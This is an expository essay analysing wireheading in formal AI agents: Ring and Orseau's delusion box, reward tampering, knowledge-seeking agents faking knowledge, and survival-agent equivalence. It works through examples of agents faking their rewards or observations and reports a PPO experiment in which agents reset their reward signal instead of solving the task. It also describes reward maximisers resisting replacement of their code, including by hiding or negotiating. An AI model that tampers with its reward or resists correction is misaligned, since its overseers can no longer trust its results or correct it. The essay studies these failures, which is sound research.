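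*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online post, calls the theorem's claim that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Wheeler describes a common view among Bayesians that supposed exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning. For example, the grower might promise to heat the greenhouse only if the agent doesn't look outside. Looking would then leave the agent without a warm greenhouse, even though nobody charged it to look. Similarly, someone who wants to be surprised by the end of a novel has a reason not to hear it in advance.

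Accepting free information doesn't refute the claim that an agent cares only about warm air or the claim that it cares only about knowledge. Declining to look at the outdoor thermometer refutes both claims, because looking would serve either goal better. Declining a free toss of the coin, which has nothing to do with the greenhouse, refutes only the claim about knowledge. An agent that cares only about warm air gets the same utility either way, so it might decline the toss without thinking about it. That choice would count against knowledge-seeking even though the agent wasn't testing anything.

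### Paying for a coin toss

To separate the two goals more clearly, the observer can charge a small price for information that is useless for anything else. Suppose the stove is keeping the air at 17 °C, and the agent can have one toss of the coin if it gives up enough fuel to make the air half a degree colder for an hour. The price is 0.05 units of utility. An agent that cares about both temperature and knowledge should buy the toss if:

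0.531 · k > 0.05, or k > 0.094

An agent that cares only about warm air (k = 0) should decline the toss, because declining gives it more utility. Buying the toss would therefore refute the claim that the agent cares only about warm air, and declining would refute the claim that k is greater than 0.094.

Offering a second toss can narrow the range of k. After one toss, another is worth only 0.211 bits, so at the same price the agent should buy it only if k is greater than 0.237. If the agent expects each offer to be the last, and buys the first toss but declines the second, its k must be between 0.094 and 0.237.

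An agent that gives up a little warmth for knowledge doesn't thereby show that it cares only about knowledge. An agent with k = 0.2 would do the same, and so would an agent that is indifferent to the cold. The observer can distinguish them by requiring a larger sacrifice, for example by having the agent open the windows in a frost and let the air fall to 2 °C. An agent that also cares about temperature would lose 0.7 in utility, so it should agree only if k is at least 1.32. An agent that cares only about knowledge should accept any loss of warmth, provided the cold doesn't stop it from learning something else.

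The observer also needs to rule out that the agent just enjoys coin tosses. One way is to offer a toss at the low price but permanently hide the result, so that the agent gets its toss but no information.

| Utility function | Free toss | Toss for 0.05 | Hidden toss for 0.05 | Toss for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature only | Either | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Temperature, plus 0.2 per bit | Accept | Accept | Decline | Decline |
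| Knowledge only | Accept | Accept | Either | Accept |

Making sure that the information is useless is harder. Suppose the agent assigns probability r to the grower later asking which side the coin favours and rewarding a correct answer with an extra hour at 20 °C, which is worth 1. One toss raises the agent's chance of answering correctly from 0.5 to 0.9, so the toss is worth 0.4r to an agent that cares only about warm air. Such an agent would give up 0.05 for the toss if r is greater than 0.125. To prevent this, the observer should destroy the coin after the toss and make sure the agent knows that nobody will ask about it.

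An agent that declines may also still value some kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure that gives R for believing something true, −W for believing something false, and 0 for suspending judgement. An agent that maximises this measure should believe a statement only if its probability is at least W/(R + W). If R is 1 and W is 10, the threshold is about 0.909. One toss raises the probability of one of the two hypotheses about the coin to only 0.9, so the agent would still suspend judgement, and a single toss is worth nothing to it.

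Two tosses have a 0.82 chance of matching, and if they match, the agent can believe that the coin favours the side it saw twice. Overall, the agent would end up with a true belief with probability 0.81 and a false one with probability 0.01, so the pair of tosses is worth 0.81 · 1 − 0.01 · 10 = 0.71. Such an agent would decline one toss at any price but might pay well for two. The observer therefore has to specify a measure of knowledge before making the offer.

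Suppose Ada runs this test on herself to find out how much she values useless information. She offers herself a toss at the low price and then declines it. She wanted to know the result of her test, so the original argument is right that the test can't show that she places no value on any knowledge, even as a means to something else. But her refusal shows that a bit of information about the coin is worth less to her than 0.094 units, or almost a degree of warmth for an hour, and it refutes the claim that she wants nothing but knowledge.

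## Faking goals that are defined by observations

The lamp in the greenhouse can fake only a reading of 20 °C, whereas the delusion box lets an agent fake any observation. Ring and Orseau argue that all their agents except the knowledge-seeker would use the box constantly.

### How the delusion box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into the box and an inner environment, which contains everything else outside the agent. They also split each action into two parts, ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the box and aᵉ acts on the inner environment. Each step then has three stages:

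1. The agent outputs ⟨d, aᵉ⟩.
2. The inner environment receives aᵉ and responds with an observation oᵉ.
3. The box runs d on oᵉ and passes the result, o = d(oᵉ), to the agent.

At first, d returns each observation unchanged, so the agent sees the inner environment as it is. In the greenhouse, the agent could send a program that replaces every temperature with 20. The inner environment cannot read d.

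The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, and only some of its hypotheses about the environment include a box. Let p be the total probability it gives to the hypotheses with a box.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar function for rewards alone. The agent's action changes the state of the environment, and the state determines how the true "inner" reward appears to the agent. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, it sees a reward of 1 whatever the inner reward is. The fake lasts as long as the sensor stays altered, so the agent doesn't have to send a new program at every step.

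The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy for this experiment if the agent maximises a reward. For agents that have no reward signal to stimulate, he considers the box only a natural extension of the idea.

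*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. Ring and Orseau's robot, which turns in circles to earn its reward for moving forward, exploits a badly chosen reward but doesn't interfere with the measurement, whereas an agent with a delusion box does. A better reward might get the robot to explore, but it wouldn't help against the box, which can turn any reward into the maximum.

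### The reward maximiser

Ring and Orseau's first agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Let r be the average reward it expects without the box if a box exists. Ring and Orseau compare two bounds on the average reward per step:

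using the box: more than p · 1

not using the box: less than p · r + (1 − p) · 1

Both bounds are deliberately unfavourable to the box. The first gives the agent nothing if it tries to use a box that doesn't exist, and the second gives it full reward in every environment without a box. Even so, the agent will use the box once the first bound is higher than the second:

p > p · r + 1 − p

p · (2 − r) > 1

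p > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold rises from 0.67 at r = 0.5 to 0.91 at r = 0.9, because an agent that expects to do better honestly has to be more certain that the box exists.

The agent may start using the box well before this. Suppose it expects an honest reward of 0.5 whether or not there is a box. If trying to use a missing box earns nothing, the agent should try once p is greater than 0.5. If aᵉ still earns the honest reward when the box is missing, any p above 0 is enough.

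With this threshold, an observer can therefore conclude more when the agent refuses to use the box than when it uses it. An agent that uses the box at p = 0.1 may be maximising its reward, depending on what it expects to lose if there is no box. But if r is 0.5, refusing to use the box at p = 0.7 refutes the claim that the agent maximises reward.

### The goal-seeker

The second agent has a goal that it can reach at most once, such as seeing a reading of 20 °C for three hours in a row. Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal and 0 at every other step. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so success after n steps is worth 2^−n.

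Suppose the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal is three steps long, but an honest plan takes ten steps because the agent has to repair the heater first. The two options are worth:

using the box: more than p · 2^−3

not using the box: at most 2^−10

The agent will therefore use the box if p is greater than 2^(3−10), or about 0.008. It doesn't need to think a box is likely, because success after three steps is worth 128 times as much as success after ten. If it could go back to the honest plan after a failed attempt, the threshold would be slightly lower, about 0.007.

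If the shortest fake has length f and the honest plan has length l, the threshold is 2^(f−l). An honest plan of four steps would raise it to 0.5 in this example. By this argument, the agent has no reason to fake if the honest plan is as short as the fake.

Ring and Orseau call the condition easy to satisfy whenever faking is quicker, but this depends on how impatient the agent is. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by only 1%, the threshold would be 0.99^7, or about 0.93. A patient goal-seeker might spend ten hours on the honest plan even if it thought a box probably existed.

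### The predictor

The third agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It predicts whichever observation is most probable given its history, and it can make the task trivial by programming the box to output the same thing every time. In the greenhouse, a predictor could leave the lamp on so that the thermometer always read 20 °C, even during a frost, and its predictions would always be correct.

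The agent can discover that there is a box long before it understands the inner environment. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors before it settles on an environment with prior probability ρ. Suppose the true environment has a prior of 2^−100, but environments with a box have a combined prior of 2^−20. The agent then makes about 20 errors before it is convinced that there is a box, and about 100 before it identifies the exact environment.

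According to Ring and Orseau, the predictor will program the box as soon as environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining probability. Most of the probability is then on environments where the box produces its constant output, so it will predict that output correctly. But if it already predicts well without the box, a probability of one half may not be enough to make faking worthwhile. Predictions score 0 or 1, so the bound for rewards applies here too. If the agent expects to be right 80% of the time without the box, it is guaranteed to prefer the box only when environments with a box have a probability above 1/(2 − 0.8), or about 0.83.

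### What the arguments assume

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements", not theorems. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard sets out the same reasoning before proposing a different kind of utility function. He agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, and points out that they don't depend on AIXI's simplicity prior. They work with any way of assigning probabilities to histories, provided that p becomes high enough.

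Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored enough for p to be as high as the argument needs. Hibbard adds that an agent can bring p arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

But an agent that maximises expected utility explores only if it expects exploring to increase its utility. Suppose a reward maximiser expects 50 units of reward over the next 100 steps, and assigns a probability of 0.01 to the existence of a box that would raise the total to 100. Finding out whether the box exists would raise its expected reward by at most 0.01 · 50 = 0.5 units. If the test means giving up 1 unit of reward, the agent will decline it and may never discover the box. It would then behave honestly for a reason unrelated to the grower's aims.

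The arguments also require utility to depend on something the box can change. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) show this with causal diagrams in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, the observations don't affect it, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting them, though it may still want to tamper with the reward signal. If a program computes the reward from the observations, the agent can gain by corrupting them. Ring and Orseau's first three agents all depend on their observations in this way. The first reads its reward from them, the second checks them against its goal, and the third tries to predict them.

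The agent must also be able to find the shortcut. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that humans can easily see how such exploits lead to reward, so there is no principled reason an advanced learning system couldn't see this too.

Majha and colleagues used AIXIjs, a JavaScript program that runs approximations of AIXI in small grid worlds, to test the role of planning. The agent searches a grid of between 7 × 7 and 20 × 20 tiles for one that dispenses rewards. It receives a small penalty for moving and a larger one for walking into a wall. In the original demonstration, described in *AIXIjs* (2017), stepping on a blue tile fakes every later reward by setting it to the largest number available. Majha and colleagues added versions in which the tile alters the reward function, the observations, or the function that produces the observations.

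Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to fake, but agents that planned far enough ahead consistently found it. In the original version, the fake reward was about 10^16, far more than the agent could get honestly. Ring and Orseau's box can deliver at most 1 per step, so an agent that already earns 0.9 gains little by using it. The experiment shows that an agent may need to plan ahead to find the blue tile, but not how agents would choose when faking is only slightly better.

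### Whose mistake is it?

Using the box is the best choice for these three agents by their own utility functions, even though the word "delusion" suggests an error. *AIXIjs* calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do.

The agent doesn't need any false beliefs. The reward maximiser can know that it wrote the 1s itself, since its utility depends on the number it receives and not on where the number came from. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a human drug user, but note that it can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world, but even they can know that they are looking at the output of a box.

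Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, measure this kind of failure as the expected difference between the agent's utility and its designer's, on a common scale, given how the agent actually behaves. By this measure, the greenhouse agent that uses the lamp is misaligned, and the grower made the mistake by choosing a function that scores the reading. Everitt and Hutter regard a short-circuited reward as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

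An agent might avoid faking if it judged every action by its present goals, as the greenhouse agent did when it applied its present utility calculation to the predicted state of the world. Tomasik (2014) argues that such an agent would refuse to rewrite its own utility function, because it would then stop pursuing its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

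This protects the utility function from being changed, but it doesn't stop the agent from faking what the function measures. A reward maximiser's present function already assigns the maximum value to a reward of 1 from the box, so the agent can fake its reward without changing its function. Tomasik allows for something similar in his example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever.

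Faking can also be a mistake by the agent's own measure if the agent isn't an ideal maximiser. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment on two tasks with agents trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents received a reward signal for satisfying their needs, and the paper proves that the total reward they could receive from it was limited. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task, even though solving it was optimal at every setting checked. A modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to make the agents solve the task again.

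The agents faked the signal, and they also refuted the claim that they maximised their total reward, because an ideal maximiser would have solved these tasks. Ring and Orseau's agents fake their signal without refuting such a claim.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, we have assumed that nothing can happen to the agent's own program, so the agent has had nothing to lose by using the box. AIXI is defined with the same assumption, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game.

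Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, had already considered environments that can read the agent's code but not change it, and introduced the Simpleton Gambit. As described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered more reward than it could get any other way if it changes itself so that it can only take some default action afterwards. An agent that maximises utility should accept a genuine offer. If it accepts a false one, it will receive very little and be unable to do anything about it.

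In their work on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write the agent's code. The inner environment stores the code, and an infinitely fast external computer runs it. The agent's action now has a third part, a proposed new version of its program. The environment can use this version or replace it with another.

To see how this changes the reward maximiser, they compare it with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent under two special conditions:

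- The only program that can replace the original agent is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action in the inner environment and always sets the box to output 0.
- The part of the observation that doesn't contain the reward has enough room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward. The agent can therefore fake its reward and still see what is happening.

The argument has four steps:

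1. While its original code is running, an optimal agent programs the box to give a reward of 1 at every step.
2. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0 from then on.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is also when the survival agent gets 1.
4. The two agents have the same horizon, so they make the same choices.

The true reward no longer matters to either agent. If a grower had been rewarding the greenhouse agent for keeping the air warm, the agent would now care about the air only if it affected the safety of its code.

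The simpleton's reward doesn't have to be 0 for this to work. Suppose it receives s at every step, and the original agent survives for k of the next m steps. The total is:

k + (m − k) · s = m · s + (1 − s) · k

If s is less than 1, this total increases with k, so the agent still tries to survive as long as possible. If s is 1, the total is m whatever happens. A simpleton that left the box set to full reward would then do as well as the original agent, which would have no reason to resist replacement.

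The argument also holds only if using the box doesn't put the agent in danger. The inner environment can't read the program in the box, but it can read the agent's code and might predict from it that the agent will use the box. Suppose it replaces any agent that does so. If the reward without the box is 0.5 and only the next step's reward counts, the reward maximiser will use the box to get a reward of 1, even though it will be replaced. An agent that wanted to keep its code would not use the box.

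The scale of the rewards can also matter if the agent's run ends. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as receiving no further observations, and show that this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and it has an option worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. On a scale from −1 to −0.1, for example, the box could offer at most −0.1 per step, so the agent would prefer death.

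Ring and Orseau's result is about an agent that already knows its environment. They think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will come to behave the same way, but Martin and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a risky step it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that the probability it assigns to dying on the path it is following tends to 0, even if the true probability doesn't. AIXI may still believe that a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped off one. If an agent also can't learn from being permanently replaced by a simpleton, a learning reward maximiser might take risks that the optimal survival agent would avoid.

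The survival agent might also be too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If the action later became safe, or even useful for survival, the agent would not find out.

The goal-seeker and the predictor face a harder choice, because they can't use the box and watch for threats at the same time. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, for example by hiding or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal honestly, unless this seemed more dangerous than faking.

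For the predictor, Ring and Orseau imagine a different simpleton, which lets all observations through unchanged. Being replaced would mean a long series of wrong predictions, so the predictor has a reason to survive. But to learn about threats, it must observe things it can't yet predict, and every surprise lowers its utility. In the greenhouse, it could leave the lamp on and correctly predict 20 °C every hour, but the thermometer wouldn't show it that the building was on fire.

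## Whether a knowledge-seeking agent can fake knowledge

A thermometer that always reads 20 °C suits an agent that wants to predict its observations, but it is useless to an agent that wants to learn from them. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau, who introduced the knowledge-seeking agent, said it would resist the delusion box because an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, since it already knows what it would introduce. He suspected, though he wasn't completely sure, that no other non-trivial utility function has this "non-falsifiability property".

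Orseau means by this that the agent can't fake its utility. His reason holds when the agent writes a reading itself, but an agent that rolls a die gets a number it didn't know in advance. Whether rolling a die lets it fake knowledge depends on how its utility function measures knowledge.

### Three measures of knowledge

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Its utility depends on ρ(h), the probability that its prior gives to the observations in the history h, given the actions in h. The lower this probability, the more of the agent's prior expectations the history has ruled out. *AIXIjs* describes two versions, which it calls Square and Shannon. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced them with an agent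 that maximises information gain. For a whole history, the three utility functions are:

Square: u(h) = −ρ(h)

Shannon: u(h) = −log₂ ρ(h)

information gain: u(h) = Σ_H P(H | h) · log₂ [P(H | h) / P(H)]

If nothing in the environment happens by chance, Shannon utility and information gain are the same number. Each observation either rules out a hypothesis or is just what that hypothesis predicted, and Bayes' rule divides the probability of every surviving hypothesis by ρ(h). Therefore:

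P(H | h) / P(H) = 1/ρ(h)

information gain = log₂ [1/ρ(h)] = −log₂ ρ(h)

When the greenhouse agent reads an accurate thermometer with four equally likely readings, ρ(h) is 1/4. Its Square utility is −0.25, and the other two measures each give 2 bits.

Square and Shannon agents can choose different observations. Suppose a humidity gauge has two equally likely readings, while a soil probe has one reading with probability 0.7 and three others with probability 0.1 each. The expected Square utility is −(0.5² + 0.5²) = −0.5 for the gauge and −(0.7² + 3 · 0.1²) = −0.52 for the probe, so a Square agent reads the gauge. A Shannon agent expects 1 bit from the gauge and 1.36 bits from the probe, so it uses the probe. Shannon utility has no upper limit, and a very rare observation can have very high utility.

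The agents can also differ in when they count their utility. Ring and Orseau use the Square measure and count utility only once, a fixed number of steps in the future. *AIXIjs* scores every observation as it arrives and adds up the scores.

### Why the delusion box teaches so little

Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box uses the Square measure, but it also works for the Shannon measure. Let B be the set of possible environments that contain a box.

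1. If the agent programs the box to produce a certain output, every environment in B produces that output.
2. The output can't rule out any environment in B, so ρ(h) can't fall below the total prior probability of B.
3. The true environment is only one member of B, so its own prior probability is lower.
4. By observing the inner environment, the agent can rule out other members of B and bring ρ(h) closer to this lower number.
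5. The agent therefore does better if it doesn't keep replacing its observations.

Suppose, as in the example of the predictor, that the true environment has a prior probability of 2^−100 and environments with a box have a combined probability of 2^−20. Fixed outputs from the box can be worth at most 20 bits, however long the agent uses it, while observations of the inner environment can be worth up to 100 bits. The corresponding Square utilities are −2^−20 and −2^−100, which differ by less than a millionth. An ideal agent still chooses the higher one because maximizing this utility is its only goal.

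Ring and Orseau's formal statement, that the *optimal* knowledge-seeking agent will not *consistently* use the box, is narrower than their conclusion. The optimal agent already knows which environment it is in and predicts its observations correctly, but its utility still depends on the original prior. It is like a teacher who knows the answers and chooses the experiments that would teach a beginner most. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

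The word "consistently" also matters, because an agent can learn something by trying the box once. Suppose the greenhouse agent gives a probability of 0.3 to there being a box, and can program it to output 7 °C, which is not one of the four possible temperatures. If there is no box, the agent will see the thermometer as usual. Trying the box is worth:

0.3 · log₂(1/0.3) + 4 · 0.175 · log₂(1/0.175) = 2.28 bits

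This is more than the 2 bits it expects from just reading the thermometer, so even an agent that cares only about the next hour should try the box. If the agent sees 7 °C, it knows that the box exists, and seeing 7 °C again would teach it nothing, so it soon has no reason to use the box. A reward maximiser may never find the box, because testing it means giving up reward.

The argument assumes the box runs ordinary programs, whose output the agent can work out for itself. If the box could also produce random output, Square and Shannon agents might leave it on permanently.

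### Dice and other noise

Suppose the greenhouse contains an eight-sided die that the agent knows to be fair. In the next hour, the agent can make one observation.

| Observation | Square utility | Shannon utility | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the thermometer | −0.25 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Roll the die | −0.125 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Read a fixed output from the box | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

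Square and Shannon agents roll the die. The information-gain agent reads the thermometer instead, because all its hypotheses assign each number on the die a probability of 1/8, so a roll would not change the probability of any hypothesis.

The coin of unknown bias shows how much of a surprise is noise. On average, Shannon utility is the sum of two parts:

surprise = information gain + noise

The first toss brings 1 bit of surprise, of which 0.531 bits are information gain. The remaining 0.469 bits are the uncertainty that would be left if the agent knew the coin's bias. After many tosses the agent roughly knows the bias, and the information gain from another toss is close to 0. A Shannon agent still gets about 0.469 bits of surprise from every toss, so it can keep tossing the coin forever.

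In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and he accepted that one could call this self-delusion. The agent sees the noise as it is and doesn't need to interfere with its observations. It fakes knowledge only in the sense that its utility rises while it learns nothing that would help it predict the next picture.

Information gain doesn't solve this problem by itself. An agent that considers only deterministic environments has no hypothesis that the die is fair. Each of its hypotheses predicts a specific sequence of rolls, such as 3, then 7, then 1. If it starts with all sequences equally likely, each roll rules out seven-eighths of those remaining, so by the equation above the agent gains 3 bits per roll. To ignore noise, an agent also needs hypotheses that involve chance. Orseau and colleagues designed their agent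 for such hypotheses.

*AIXIjs* demonstrates the difference in a 10 × 10 grid of tiles. A tile next to the agent's starting position produces random observations from a set so large that each is less likely than anything the agent expects to find elsewhere. Square and Shannon agents stop there and watch the noise, whereas the information-gain agent explores the grid.

The thesis also tests the agents in a maze without this tile. A single dispenser, hidden somewhere in the maze, gives a reward three-quarters of the time. In one version, the agent knows there is exactly one dispenser and only has to find it. In the other, it learns about each tile separately. The following figures are the average share of reachable tiles the agents visited in 200 steps, over 50 runs.

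| Agent | Knows there is one dispenser | Learns about each tile separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Square | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Shannon | 65.9% | 72.7% |

In the version with one known dispenser, Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser once they find it, because its payouts are the only thing they still can't predict. A payout probability of 0.75 gives an average of 0.81 bits of surprise per step. The information-gain agent then has nothing left to learn and walks at random, which accounts for at least part of its lead. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 30 percentage points. The information-gain agent's advantage is clearer in the version where agents learn about each tile separately, and its standard deviation in that version was less than 1 point.

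Square and Shannon agents also collected more reward in the one-dispenser version than an agent designed to maximise reward. The thesis has no good explanation for this. An observer who saw these agents standing on the dispenser could easily conclude that they wanted the payouts.

A Shannon agent can choose badly even without noise if its probabilities don't add up to 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example with two equally likely environments and two actions, α and β. After α, the agent sees 0 with probability 0.1 in one environment, and 1 with probability 0.1 in the other. After β, it sees 0 with probability 0.5 in both. If it sees nothing, the environment has ended. Only α can distinguish the environments, but the agent values the two actions as follows:

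α: −2 · 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 = 0.432

β: −0.5 · log₂ 0.5 = 0.5

The agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing. The calculation leaves out the probability that the environment ends and treats the missing probability as uncertainty about what the agent will see. If we rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1, α is worth 1 bit and β is worth 0, so the agent chooses α. Rescaling fixes this example, but it doesn't stop a Shannon agent from rolling a fair die.

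### Making something to find out

Suppose the agent rolls the die under a cup and looks at it an hour later. Until it looks, the number is a fact about the greenhouse that it doesn't know. If its hypotheses include one for each number under the cup, looking yields 3 bits of information gain. It can then roll the die again to create something new to find out. So an agent can fake knowledge even if it measures information gain, much as it could know the air temperature by setting it.

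Hypotheses about how the environment works prevent this. Once the agent knows that the die is fair, these hypotheses all give every number the same probability, so the agent learns nothing about them by looking under the cup. Hypotheses about a fixed time before the agent acted also prevent it, since rolling a die today can't create a fact about yesterday.

Fixing the hypotheses in advance also limits the total information the agent can expect to gain. For an agent that remembers everything, expected information gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs, and entropy can't fall below 0. An agent that starts with four equally likely hypotheses can therefore expect to gain at most 2 bits over its whole life, whatever it does. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that adds new hypotheses about every roll, or to one whose prior has infinite entropy, which is possible if it considers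 infinitely many environments.

The choice of hypotheses also determines which facts are worth learning. *AIXIjs* calls knowledge an objective quantity except for the choice of prior and environments, but this choice can completely change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the greenhouse floor has 1,000 pebbles, each equally likely to have its pale or its dark side up. If the agent has a hypothesis for every arrangement, the pebbles are worth 1,000 bits and the air temperature only 2. An agent that can photograph a hundred pebbles an hour will photograph them before it reads the thermometer.

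The agent gains real information by photographing pebbles, and it isn't deceiving itself. A grower who wanted it to learn about the greenhouse climate could still complain that it had raised its utility without doing so. If the grower removes the hypotheses about pebbles, the agent no longer gains utility by photographing them. But someone then has to decide in advance what is worth knowing, much as the designer of any other utility function has to decide what is worth having.

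An agent can benefit from starting with a bad prior only if it can choose that prior. If it gives the truth a probability of 0.01 and then finds out the truth, it gains 6.64 bits. Before it looks, though, it expects to gain only 0.08 bits, because it thinks it will probably confirm what it already believes. An agent that could make itself believe something false, and then count the bits it gained by correcting the mistake, could repeat this to gain bits without limit.

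### Forgetting and editing beliefs

Forgetting would work in a similar way. After reading the thermometer, the agent could erase the result, return to its earlier beliefs and read the thermometer again. It can't do this in the usual model, where the history only grows.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring treat the agent's memory as part of the environment, so the environment can alter it. They describe an environment that lets the agent's record grow for a number of steps, deletes the last half of those steps, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. The agent can't tell that anything is missing, because every action left in the record is one it would have taken. If the record contained an action it would not have taken, the agent could prove that the record was false.

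If the agent has a reliable watch, it can also check that its record has the right number of steps. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still alter the records of some agents forever without their noticing. Reward maximisers and predictors can settle into behaviour that the environment can compute, which lets it write a false record that looks right. With a knowledge-seeking agent, they argue, it can do so only a finite number of times:

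1. Suppose the environment could always predict the agent's next action.
2. There could then be another environment that differed only in what happened after an action the agent never took.
3. The agent would never find out which of the two it was in.
4. This contradicts the proof that the agent eventually learns its environment.

Orseau and Ring note a gap in this argument. The environment might be able to turn the true record into a false one with a simple rule, such as swapping certain symbols, without predicting the agent's actions.

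Their argument is about memories that the environment changes without the agent's knowledge. An agent that erases a reading on purpose may not care whether it can later detect the gap. Whether erasing the reading increases the agent's utility depends on how its utility function adds up what it learns. The next table compares three methods of adding this up. The first three rows start from four equally likely temperatures, and the last starts from a belief of 0.9 about the coin.

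| What the agent does | Sum of separate information gains | Total fall in entropy | Information gain from the true history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the thermometer | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Reads it, forgets the result and reads it again | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Makes itself certain of 20 °C without reading it | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and back again | 5.07 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

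Information gain is never negative, so an agent that adds up its separate gains loses nothing by forgetting. An agent that measures its entropy loses 2 bits when it forgets and gets them back when it reads the thermometer again, but it can still increase its utility by making itself certain of something, true or false. Only the measure in the last column rules out all of these tricks, because it uses what the agent should believe given its prior and everything it has actually observed. The agent can't change that by editing its beliefs. Square and Shannon utilities also prevent these tricks if they use the true history.

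If knowledge is defined as ruling out possible worlds, edited beliefs don't count as knowledge either. An agent that makes itself certain that the temperature is 20 °C still has no evidence against 12 °C, so it doesn't know the temperature, even if its guess happens to be right.

A real program must calculate its utility from a stored record, which may differ from the true history. An agent that could write to this record could add a hundred imaginary rolls of an eight-sided die and raise its Shannon utility by 300 bits. As with the lamp, an agent that maximises its program's future output will add the imaginary rolls, while one that evaluates the predicted history with its present utility function gains nothing from them.

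*A Possible Solution to Hedonic Recursion in Self-Modifying Agents* (2013), a blog post about Orseau's interview, objects that knowledge-seeking agents have a fixed utility function. If they could modify it, the post argues, they would eventually turn into reward maximisers, or at least build some to collect more data. A knowledge-seeking agent could sensibly build a reward maximiser to collect data, but it would normally have no reason to become one if it judged the change by its present utility function.

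### Agents with limited computing power

Orseau's claim that an agent already knows what it would introduce assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from its own knowledge, which real agents don't. Suppose the greenhouse agent programs the delusion box to display the decimal digits of 1/97, one per hour. If the agent can't do the division itself, each digit might surprise it as much as the roll of a ten-sided die, which would give a Shannon agent 3.32 bits per hour.

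An ideal agent would learn nothing from these digits because it could work them out beforehand. If knowledge means ruling out possible worlds, even a limited agent learns nothing from them, because the digits of 1/97 are the same in every possible world and the agent counts as already knowing them. That seems wrong, because someone who does a long division usually learns the answer. Whether the agent is faking depends on what its designers wanted it to know. It isn't faking if they wanted it to learn arithmetic, but if they wanted it to learn about the greenhouse, its utility should count only information about the greenhouse, and the digits provide none.

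A limited agent can also gain bits through errors in its calculations. If approximation errors move a belief from 0.5 to 0.6 and back, without any new observation, each change counts as about 0.03 bits of information gain. A thousand such changes would add up to about 29 bits. Measuring the fall in entropy avoids this because the changes cancel out.

*AIXIjs* used an approximation of this kind because, when the agent learned about each tile separately, calculating the entropy of all its beliefs together took too long. The program instead took the estimated probability that each tile was a dispenser, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy. This worked well in a small maze, where the agent visited almost every tile. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an approximation of its information gain might find a way to raise the approximation without learning.

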